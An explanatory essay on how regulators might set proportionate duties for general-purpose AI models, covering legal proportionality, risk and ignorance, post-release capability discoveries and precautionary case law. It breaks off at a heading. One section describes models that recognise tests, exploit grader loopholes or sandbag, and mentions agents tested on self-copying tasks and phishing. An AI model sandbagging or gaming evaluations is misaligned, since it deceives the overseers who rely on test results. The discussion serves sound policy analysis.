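# Proportionate duties for general-purpose AI models whose risks are unknown at release

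## What is a risk-proportionate duty, and why do general-purpose models make it hard to set?

A risk-proportionate duty is an obligation that grows with the danger someone creates. The owner of a chemical plant faces more inspections than the owner of a bakery, and few people object, because the same inspections at the bakery would cost a lot and prevent very little. Lawmakers have applied this idea to artificial intelligence, and the best-known example is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. According to *Risk levels*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, higher risk brings stricter rules under the Act, so spam filters and computer games that use AI face few rules or none. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, by the legal scholar Smuha, describes the Act as essentially product-safety law.

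Product-safety law works best when people know what the product is for. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. A developer releases a model by making it available to others, either as a service hosted on the developer's own computers or by publishing its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. At release, nobody knows everything the model can do or everything people will do with it, so there is no definite risk on which to base a proportionate duty.

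### Two meanings of proportionality

So far, "proportionality" has meant scaling a company's duty to the risk the company creates. In law, the word can also mean a limit on government, and the two meanings are easily confused. For example, the Treaty on European Union, in its *Title I Common Provisions*, bars the Union from going further than necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives.

Courts apply that limit through a three-step proportionality test, which *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out for AI regulation. First, the measure must serve a legitimate aim and have at least some minimum effect (suitability). Second, there must be no less restrictive measure that would work equally well (necessity). Third, the measure's burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit (balance).

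In a hypothetical case, a regulator wants to stop criminals from using a hosted model to write fraudulent emails, and orders the developer to check every customer's passport. If criminals can get round the check with stolen passports, the order does almost nothing and is unsuitable. If the check works, the developer might still object that checking only the customers who send thousands of requests a day would catch just as many fraudsters. If that is true, the wider order is unnecessary. A less burdensome check that caught half as many would not make the order unnecessary, because only alternatives that work at least as well count at the necessity step. That check becomes relevant at the balancing step, where somebody has to decide whether catching the other half is worth the trouble to millions of honest customers.

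Nobody can decide that without some idea of how much fraud there is and how much damage it does, so the legal test requires much the same information as scaling the duties does. Mougan and colleagues include the model's risk profile among the things to weigh at the balancing step. A risk profile is the set of harms a model could cause, with the likelihood and severity of each, given who can use the model and how. Mougan and colleagues add that the estimate, and people's confidence in it, can change over the model's life.

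The wording of the balancing step partly determines how much a missing estimate matters. In the version above, a measure fails only if its burden *clearly* outweighs its benefit, so a measure of unknown benefit has a fair chance of surviving. ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, requires the adjudicator to establish that the benefit exceeds the harm, which is much harder when nobody knows the benefit. The precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before science has established a risk, is also relevant when the benefit is unknown. Regulators have some discretion where the assessment is complex and technical.

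### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In the AI Act's list of definitions, the European Commission's *Article 3*, "risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of 1 million euros has an expected cost of 1,000 euros. Where several harms are possible, one multiplies each probability *p* by its severity *s* and adds up the results:

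R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

The Act's definition does not require multiplying probability by severity, and doing so may be a poor guide at the extremes. The formula gives a certain loss of 1,000 euros the same weight as a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion, and a legislature could reasonably worry more about the billion. But the formula does show that an assessor needs a list of harms, with numbers for the probability and severity of each.

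Often the numbers do not exist. The economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, used "risk" only for what people can measure and called the rest uncertainty. Stirling, a researcher on science policy who took up Knight's distinction in *Nature* in 2010, thinks risk methods can work for consumer products in normal use, airline safety statistics and familiar diseases. All three involve events that have happened often enough to count.

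*Twelve late lessons*, a 2001 European Environment Agency study of hazards that governments were slow to act on, distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. An assessor faces *risk* when all the possible outcomes are known and each has a usable probability. Under *uncertainty*, the assessor can name the outcomes but has no sound basis for the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, there are possible outcomes that nobody has thought of.

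Their example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs were inert under normal conditions and, by conventional measures, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. In 1974, scientists first proposed a mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. An assessor in 1960 could have calculated everything correctly and still estimated a risk close to zero. While uncertainty shows up in a risk calculation as a wide range of possible answers, ignorance makes a proportionate duty harder to set because the harm that matters is missing from the calculation.

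The European Environment Agency distinguishes "societal" ignorance, where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from "institutional" ignorance, where somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. For example, a regulator may not know that a model can do something dangerous, even though a few users have already discovered it.

### The credit-scoring tool and the general-purpose model

Suppose a bank buys a tool that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. The developer trained it on facts about past borrowers and whether they repaid. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why such task-specific tools are comparatively easy to assess. The developer holds back some of the data from training, runs the tool on it and counts how often the predictions match the known results. The assessment covers only one task and one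 kind of input, and another assessor using the same data and measure should get the same answer. The developer and customer often build the tool together, so both know the possible harms or can at least foresee them. The tool might reject people who would have repaid, or reject members of some group more often than it should.

As a made-up example, suppose 100,000 people who would repay apply to the bank each year. If the tool rejects 2 percent of them, and each of those 2,000 people pays 500 euros extra to borrow elsewhere, the harm is 1 million euros a year. A yearly audit that costs 50,000 euros and halves the error rate would prevent 500,000 euros of that harm, so a regulator could defend requiring it. At a tiny lender with 500 such applicants, the same audit would prevent only 2,500 euros of harm, and the regulator ought to ask for something lighter. Discrimination is harder to express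 in euros, but the bank can at least count rejections by group.

The developer of a general-purpose language model first trains it to fill in missing words in a vast amount of text, a task that no customer wants done. The resulting model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with computer code. Wang and colleagues stress that the harms from such uses have little in common: a legal draft may contain invented material or reveal a client's confidential information, while bad code may leave a security hole. Other companies can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, for purposes the original developer may not know about.

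An assessor can name some of the harms that would go into the formula. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, lists several, including a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. The outcome in this case is clear enough, but the probability is hard to estimate. It depends on how many people who want to make such a weapon get access to the model, how much it helps them, and whether they can manage the laboratory work. The assessor has no long run of past cases to base these figures on, and so faces uncertainty in the strict sense.

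Other harms have not been identified yet. Anderljung and colleagues describe an "unexpected capabilities problem" in which dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably, both during development and after release. A model might also be good at too many tasks for anyone to test them all. Even a complete list of its abilities would not identify every harm, because harm also depends on who uses the model. A model that writes good advertising copy is useful to both a company and a propagandist, and Anderljung and colleagues see no way to tell during development which of them will use it.

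The regulator therefore lacks the risk profile it needs to set a proportionate duty for a general-purpose model. It has a fairly complete list of harms for the bank's tool, with rough numbers attached. On the day a general-purpose model is released, the regulator has only a partial list with few numbers, and it cannot tell how much is missing. A duty on the scale of the bank's audit might be far too heavy or far too light.

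The contrast is one of degree. Stirling warns that unforeseen possibilities can undermine risk estimates even in familiar fields, and a credit-scoring tool may well harm someone in a way that no one at the bank foresaw. How well a firm can estimate risk also depends on its place in the supply chain. If the bank builds its loan scoring on a general-purpose model, the bank's own system has a specific purpose, a set of applicants and errors that the bank can count. The model's developer, which may also have sold access to thousands of other firms, knows hardly more about the model's risks than before.

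### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting until the list fills up makes control harder, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but, in words that Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "control has become costly and slow".

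The power to control a technology fades because people arrange their lives and businesses around it and then resist changes to it. With AI models the loss of control can be more literal, because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy and the developer cannot recall them.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, finds that the information problem is worst when an innovation creates general capabilities with a wide range of uses, as smartphones and genetic manipulation do. It also gives good evidence that the dilemma is not absolute. Governments have coped fairly well with new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, such as a new process that gave off a pollutant chemists already understood. They have also coped with civil aviation and nuclear power, where nobody could calculate the chance of a disaster with much confidence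 but technically competent operators could build in many layers of protection. Regulation was slow and bitter mostly in cases where the mechanism of harm was new, as with CFCs.

By that standard, a general-purpose model looks like a mixed case. Email fraud is an old harm even when the fraudster uses a model to commit it, but an ability that nobody suspected the model of having is closer to the CFCs.

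Collingridge advised worrying less about prediction and more about the consequences of being wrong. Genus and Stirling describe his preference for choices that leave alternatives open and have a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. A developer who can withdraw a feature overnight is better placed than one who cannot, even if both know equally little about what the feature will do.

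### What might bring a duty into force

Every duty needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. The trigger can be something easier to measure than the risk itself. A fire code, for example, may depend on how many people a room can hold, which an inspector can work out, rather than on the chance of a fire, which is much harder to estimate. For models without a prior risk estimate, Mougan and colleagues similarly suggest starting from early indicators such as the training data or the number of potential users. Three kinds of trigger recur in laws and proposed laws.

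A use-based duty applies when someone offers or uses a system for a particular purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the AI Act's four tiers of use, which range from prohibited to largely unregulated.

A compute threshold applies once a model's training has used more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic operations. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ FLOP as a figure that perhaps no model had yet reached.

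Under a capability threshold, a duty applies when tests show that a model can do a specified thing, such as give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer or an outside evaluator runs the tests, and the duty applies regardless of the model's size or advertised purpose.

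## What has been discovered about models after release, and why did testing miss it?

A capability threshold brings a duty into force only if somebody's tests find the capability. Since 2022, researchers and users have several times got far more out of an existing model than earlier tests had suggested. In some cases, someone found a better way to bring out an ability the model already had. In others, people added the ability by giving the model tools, writing software around it or training it further. People have also used known abilities in unexpected ways. Some harms become visible only once millions of people use a model, or once the same people have used it for months.

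A duty to investigate is only fair if the developer had some chance of finding something, so it matters whether an ability was already hidden in the model at release or came from a program someone else wrote later. A developer can test its own model for hidden abilities on its own computers, but it has much less chance of predicting what programs other people will write.

### Abilities that were there all along

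*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that one extra sentence could make a language model much better at arithmetic. Adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer from text-davinci-002, an existing OpenAI model, raised its accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, two sets of arithmetic word problems. The model's weights did not change, so anyone with access to it could have gotten the better results by typing the sentence.

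The prompt probably works because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, using what it has already written to produce each new piece. Suppose a shopkeeper buys three boxes of 12 pencils and sells seven. A model that must immediately say how many are left has to multiply and subtract in one step. If it first writes that there are 36 pencils, it then only has to subtract seven.

The same prompt can also lower accuracy. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) reports its effect on ten sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 0.2 to 57.6 percent on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, but fell from 72.6 to 64.6 percent on a set of commonsense questions and by about two points on some simple addition and subtraction problems. A tester who had tried the prompt only on the commonsense questions would reasonably have concluded that it was not worth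 using.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating is able to solve it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been asked in the wrong way, and the score alone doesn't show which.

An example from July 2026 shows how large the error can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more moves than a human reference player. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the low scores puzzled the company's researchers because the model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

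The test set-up was largely at fault. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3 percent and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

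Later models show the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one that let it carry its reasoning from move to move. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent on the same two set-ups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a similar gap for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent on the adapted set-up. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

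By September, testers knew to try both arrangements, so the gaps they published were no longer surprising. The July result was a surprise, and OpenAI found the cause because the low score looked wrong beside the model's other results. If the test had measured weapons knowledge, a low score would have been good news, and the developer would have had less reason to look for a fault in the test.

### Abilities that people add

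OpenAI's two settings only removed an obstacle, but in the same month an outside team built software that gave the same model a new way to play. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35 percent on the public games, again with its weights unchanged. The team reran any game that scored below 80 with the model at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, which raises the overall score a little. Even so, the same model had scored 13, 38 and 95 percent on the same games, depending on the software around it.

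Researchers call such software scaffolding. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts post-training enhancements, or ways to add to a finished model, into five types. Some give a model tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting techniques change the text given to the model. Scaffolding organises the model's work, for instance by splitting a job among several copies of it. Solution-choice techniques produce many answers and pick one. Data techniques produce better material for fine-tuning. The types overlap a good deal, since an agent that browses the web and checks its own work uses at least three.

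Additions to a model can give it entirely new abilities. In 2023, a team led by Boiko connected copies of GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals and a robot that handles liquids. Given an instruction as short as the name of a drug to make, the system could look up a procedure and write the code to control the robot. GPT-4 cannot handle liquids on its own, so no test of the model alone could have measured how well it would do this with a robot.

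When a model's weights are public, the developer may never hear about such additions. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, to run on a single graphics card. The scaffolding had the model keep files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. Partway through the run, the system switched to weights that had been trained further. It scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard in a nine-hour run. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together rather than to any single component, which suggests that testing the components one at a time would not have predicted it.

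### Measuring the improvement in training computation

Is ten points more on a mathematics test a bigger improvement than ten points more on a coding test? There is no obvious answer, so Davidson and colleagues convert both into the extra training computation that would have bought the same improvement. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation *C*, and with the enhancement it reaches a certain score. Let *C′* be the computation needed to train a model that reaches that score without the enhancement. Then:

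compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Step-by-step reasoning is a simple example. Shortly before Kojima's paper, Wei and colleagues had shown models a few worked solutions before each question. On GSM8K, this helped the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters would have. Google had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so training computation grew roughly in line with the number of parameters. The gain from the worked solutions was therefore equivalent to using about nine times as much training computation.

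Often no larger model matches the improved score, so Davidson and colleagues have to estimate the equivalent increase in training computation. In one example, they consider a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that the best one can be selected. Training the verifier on human judgements of each step, instead of on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by 8 points. A model with 200 times the training computation had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, the better feedback was equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200 to the power of 8/20, or about 8.

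Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some were above 20. One example of each type gives an idea of the range:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
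| Prompting | Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on two arithmetic tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores and tests many attempts at a program | Above 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved | Above 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

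Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much computation as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, and the cheapest techniques, which needed a hundredth as much, would cost about $5,000. The enhanced model can cost far more to use, as the last column shows, which would matter to a company with millions of customers but hardly to someone who wants to do one dangerous thing once.

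These costs exclude labour. People judged 800,000 steps of reasoning for the verifier, which at five seconds a step would take more than a thousand hours. That would be hard for a lone enthusiast but feasible for a company.

The gains are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from other people's papers, usually one per technique. Researchers who invent a technique tend to test it on tasks where it works well, and they are more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model if it makes the technique look good. The larger PaLM model was also trained too little for its size, which made it too easy to beat. When Davidson and colleagues looked at step-by-step prompting on newer models, they found smaller gains.

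The ratio can also mislead when the measurements are sound. If extra training computation hardly helps with a task, even a modest improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in computation. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers, the estimate on a mathematics test was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues regard some of these figures as implausible. A ratio of 20 on one test also doesn't mean that a model is as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation, because most enhancements help only with certain tasks. The model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, but it got no better at translation.

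Even allowing for these doubts, cheap techniques can greatly improve a finished model at particular tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supports this, finding that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of the most important is to let a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, much as Kojima's prompt did.

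However, the survey cannot show how often a model surprises people after release. It counts all work done after the main training run, much of which developers do before release. Its figures therefore describe how much room for improvement a model has after training, only some of which is left at release.

### New uses for known abilities

An engineer named Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter that one of Napoleon's generals received in 1809. The letter, about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, had been unread in an online archive, and decoding it took six hours. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that this could have taken weeks without digital tools, and that Church had to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October 2026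 that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September.

By then nobody doubted that the leading models could find patterns, write code and read French. Church thought AI mostly contributed persistence. Historians already had methods that worked on such ciphers, but they were slow, and the historians had more important things to do. A model made the work fast enough to be worth an amateur's spare time.

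Tests before release usually measure what a model can do, and they are bad at revealing how people will use it. Some uses are harmful even though they rely on an ability the developers advertised. For example, people have used image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

In such cases, a better test would often have changed nothing. If OpenAI had tried GPT-6 Astra on the Napoleonic letter, it would have learned that the model could read the letter, but not how many people owned a coded document or wanted to read someone else's.

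### Harms that need many users or a long time

Some failures are too rare for a test to catch. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one conversation out of every 100,000, and the developer tries 10,000 conversations before release. The chance that none of them goes wrong is:

(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

So nine times out of ten the developer would see no failures. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them had one conversation a week with this model, about 7,000 of those conversations would go wrong every week. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure before release, the developer would need to test about 300,000 conversations that resemble those of real users.

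A larger test helps find rare failures, but it does little to reveal harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot gradually leads a lonely person to stop seeing friends, each conversation may look kind and sensible, and a reviewer who reads a million of them separately could approve every one. To detect the harm, the developer would have to follow the same people for months, by which time it would probably want to release the next model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering, but that fault was easier to catch because users noticed it within days.

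Some harms also arise because many people rely on the same model. If one employer screens applicants with a slightly unfair model, it turns away some people who deserved an interview, but most of them find work elsewhere. If every employer in town uses that model, the same people may be turned away everywhere. A test of the model would show the same small unfairness whether one employer used it or all of them did.

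These harms remain hard to measure after release. People already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and many cases are documented, but Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are is still limited. A regulator may therefore learn after release that a harm exists and still lack the data it needs to set a proportionate duty.

### Models that can recognise a test

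Testing before release assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Researchers often call the difference between results before release and behaviour afterwards the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder. More models now distinguish tests from real use, and more exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

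The two problems can push a score in opposite directions. Exploiting a loophole, such as by finding the answer file instead of solving the problem, makes a model look better at the task than it is. If a model recognises that it is being tested for a dangerous capability, it might perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users about both problems in GPT-6.2 Astra and describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's judgement and does not establish how often either problem occurs.

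A model that recognizes tests is a worse problem than a rare failure because a bigger test may not help. Every extra test conversation gives the developer another chance to see the rare medical failure. But if a model behaves well whenever a question looks like a test question, another 100,000 such questions will give the same reassuring result. The developer would have to make the test look more like ordinary use and would need some way to tell whether it had succeeded.

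### How much do these cases prove?

Such examples are a biased sample, so they do not show that almost anything could lie undiscovered in any model. Researchers seldom publish a prompt that makes no difference. Similarly, a newspaper will report that an engineer has decoded a letter to one of Napoleon's generals, but not that another engineer failed to decode one after a week of trying.

Tomokiyo's list is unusually good evidence because Tomokiyo drew it up before the models succeeded, so it includes their failures too. The models solved most of the ciphers, and Tomokiyo expects a few of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help a model with them. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar advantage, since the games and the scoring were the same for everyone. Even these two cases are weak evidence about other tasks, where a better set-up might bring no improvement.

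Some apparent discoveries of hidden abilities result from underestimating what the original model could do. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights in a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the original model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93 percent of the problems. With its long reasoning mode off, which is the default, the unmodified model already scored between 44 and 52 percent. On another small model that rarely got stuck repeating itself, similar changes raised the score from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent.

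Most of the discoveries, such as those involving arithmetic problems, puzzle games and old letters, were also harmless. Church's success with a historical cipher is no direct evidence of a threat to modern encryption, which is very different. Inferring a danger from these cases requires assuming that the same methods would improve dangerous abilities about as much. That is plausible for general methods such as better memory or more careful reasoning, but less plausible when a task depends on manual skill in a laboratory.

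Early evidence on whether models could do dangerous tasks was mixed. Davidson and colleagues describe tests from 2023 in which researchers gave language models scaffolding and asked them to do things that might help a program survive and copy itself. The agents could find a password in a set of files, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet. One agent researched a person online and drafted a personal phishing email, with several serious mistakes. Those models are long out of date, so their failures are not a reason for confidence about current ones, but they show that scaffolding alone did not produce every ability that people feared. OpenAI had a similar experience in 2019, when it held back its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse and then saw little misuse.

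Developers also search harder for dangerous abilities than for harmless ones such as reading Napoleonic ciphers. For example, Anthropic noticed the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview before any general release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. So developers probably miss dangerous abilities less often than people discover harmless ones by chance, though nobody has measured either rate.

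On the evidence here, someone could have foreseen nearly all of the discoveries. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were features of OpenAI's own service. Researchers were already building AI systems to break ciphers, and Tomokiyo's list was on the internet for any developer to try. Even step-by-step prompting had a forerunner. In 2021, Nye and colleagues asked models to write their working in a "scratchpad" before answering. Much of this was what the European Environment Agency calls institutional ignorance, because somebody had the relevant knowledge and the people running the tests did not use it.

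The developers were less careless than these discoveries make them look. Each discovery would have been easy for someone who knew what to try, but testers have to choose among an enormous number of things to try, and it is hard to know which of them matter. With 500 tasks, 20 styles of prompt and 10 sets of tools, there are already 100,000 combinations, before anyone has fine-tuned the model or written new scaffolding.

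The number falls sharply once a technique is well known, because testers can then apply it first and to everything. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a minimum. A regulator could fairly have blamed a developer for failing to try step-by-step prompts in 2023, but hardly in 2020.

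## Can the law impose a burden before the risk has been shown?

Courts in Europe and the United States let governments restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful, but they differ on how much a government must show first. In 2002, European judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite incomplete scientific evidence. In 1980, the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on a chemical because the agency had not found that the risk was significant. Before a regulator imposes duties on AI developers, either it or the legislature has to decide which of these standards to meet.

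### Acting on incomplete evidence in the EU

In a February 2000 communication on its use of the precautionary principle, the European Commission treated whether to act and how to act as separate decisions. A government may act when the science is inconclusive but there are signs that the effects could be dangerous and inconsistent with the level of protection it has chosen. The measure should be proportionate to that level of protection, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to review. The Commission also wanted governments to be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

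The EU's Court of First Instance applied the precautionary principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers had been feeding animals small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, making a group of related medicines ineffective. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

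The company had a reasonable case. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that Denmark raised the alarm although its doctors did not yet use that group of medicines. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban.

The court nevertheless upheld the ban. Authorities need not wait for full proof that a risk is real and serious, or for the harm to happen. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on unverified conjecture, or aim for zero risk, since nobody can prove that a product will never do harm. The Council had to show that its scientific assessment was as thorough as the circumstances allowed and gave it enough information to conclude objectively that virginiamycin was a risk.

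Scientists assess the risk, but politicians decide how much risk is acceptable, and they may consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. As Segnana notes, the court stressed that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. The ban was easier to undo, and the Council had described it as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research.

The fear that a model will help a novice make a biological weapon would probably pass this test. Several developers have tested their models and could not rule it out, which is incomplete evidence but more than conjecture. A regulator who merely suspects that a new model has some dangerous ability nobody has thought of has a much weaker case. In 1960, a ban on CFCs would have failed the *Pfizer* test, because no scientist had yet proposed a way for them to damage the ozone layer. As the court applied it, the precautionary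 principle supports acting on an identified risk that is still uncertain, but does little to support acting on a risk nobody has identified. The AI Act has a similar limit. According to *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, providers must anticipate misuse that is reasonably foreseeable.

A companion case suggests a partial solution. The Council had also banned bacitracin zinc, another antibiotic, without consulting the scientific committee. According to the court's press release, reprinted by Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the judges accepted this because the Council already knew enough about other antibiotics of the same class.

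A regulator could argue in the same way that the next model will probably surprise its developer because earlier ones did. Those earlier surprises may be a good enough reason to make the developer look for dangerous abilities, but they are a poor reason to ban the model, because they do not identify a suspected mechanism of harm like the one the antibiotics shared.

### What regulators owe in return for discretion

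Mougan and colleagues trace regulators' discretion in complex technical matters to the European Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991). The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope, which was exempt from customs duty unless a manufacturer in the European Community made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The customs office first admitted the microscope duty-free but later demanded about 31,000 marks. After the university objected, the Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent, and the customs office refused the exemption.

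The court agreed that the Commission needed discretion to make such technical judgements, but declared the Commission's decision invalid. The Commission had followed a group of experts without showing that they knew enough about chemistry or biology, two of the fields in which the university would use the microscope. Nobody had given the university a chance to put its case, even though it knew best what it needed the instrument for. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

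An authority with discretion must examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. An EU regulator that orders an expensive test of a model does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. It could still lose in court if its experts understood software but knew nothing about the biological risk in question, or if it ignored the developer's account of how the model works. These duties do not protect a developer from a regulator that follows them but turns out to be wrong about the risk.

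### The Benzene case

The US Supreme Court required more of the regulator in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, had cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1.

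OSHA had very little evidence that benzene caused harm at 10 parts per million or below. One study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when the expected number was 0.2, but all three had probably also worked with other carcinogens. The agency relied instead on a general policy of assuming that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk unless somebody proves otherwise, so it chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. OSHA estimated that companies would spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would be exposed to less benzene as a result.

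The Court struck down the limit. Four of the nine justices read the statute as requiring OSHA to find a significant risk before it set any standard, and three of them also thought OSHA had to show that such a risk was "more likely than not". A fifth justice voted against the limit for other reasons, and four dissented.

Those three justices denied that this was a "mathematical straitjacket". They said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But it did have to decide whether the risk was significant, and it had not done so. A year later, the US Supreme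 Court upheld an OSHA limit on cotton dust without requiring the agency to weigh costs against benefits. Once OSHA had found a significant risk, it could set the strictest limit that was feasible.

Neither the European nor the American court accepted zero risk as a goal or made the regulator wait for deaths before acting. But the Council might well have lost under the American "more likely than not" standard, since its own scientific committee was unconvinced.

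The Benzene case also interpreted only one statute. The three justices pointed out that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove that a substance was safe. Congress could do the same for AI models. An agency that imposed that burden on its own, under a statute like OSHA's, would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Heavier burdens need firmer evidence

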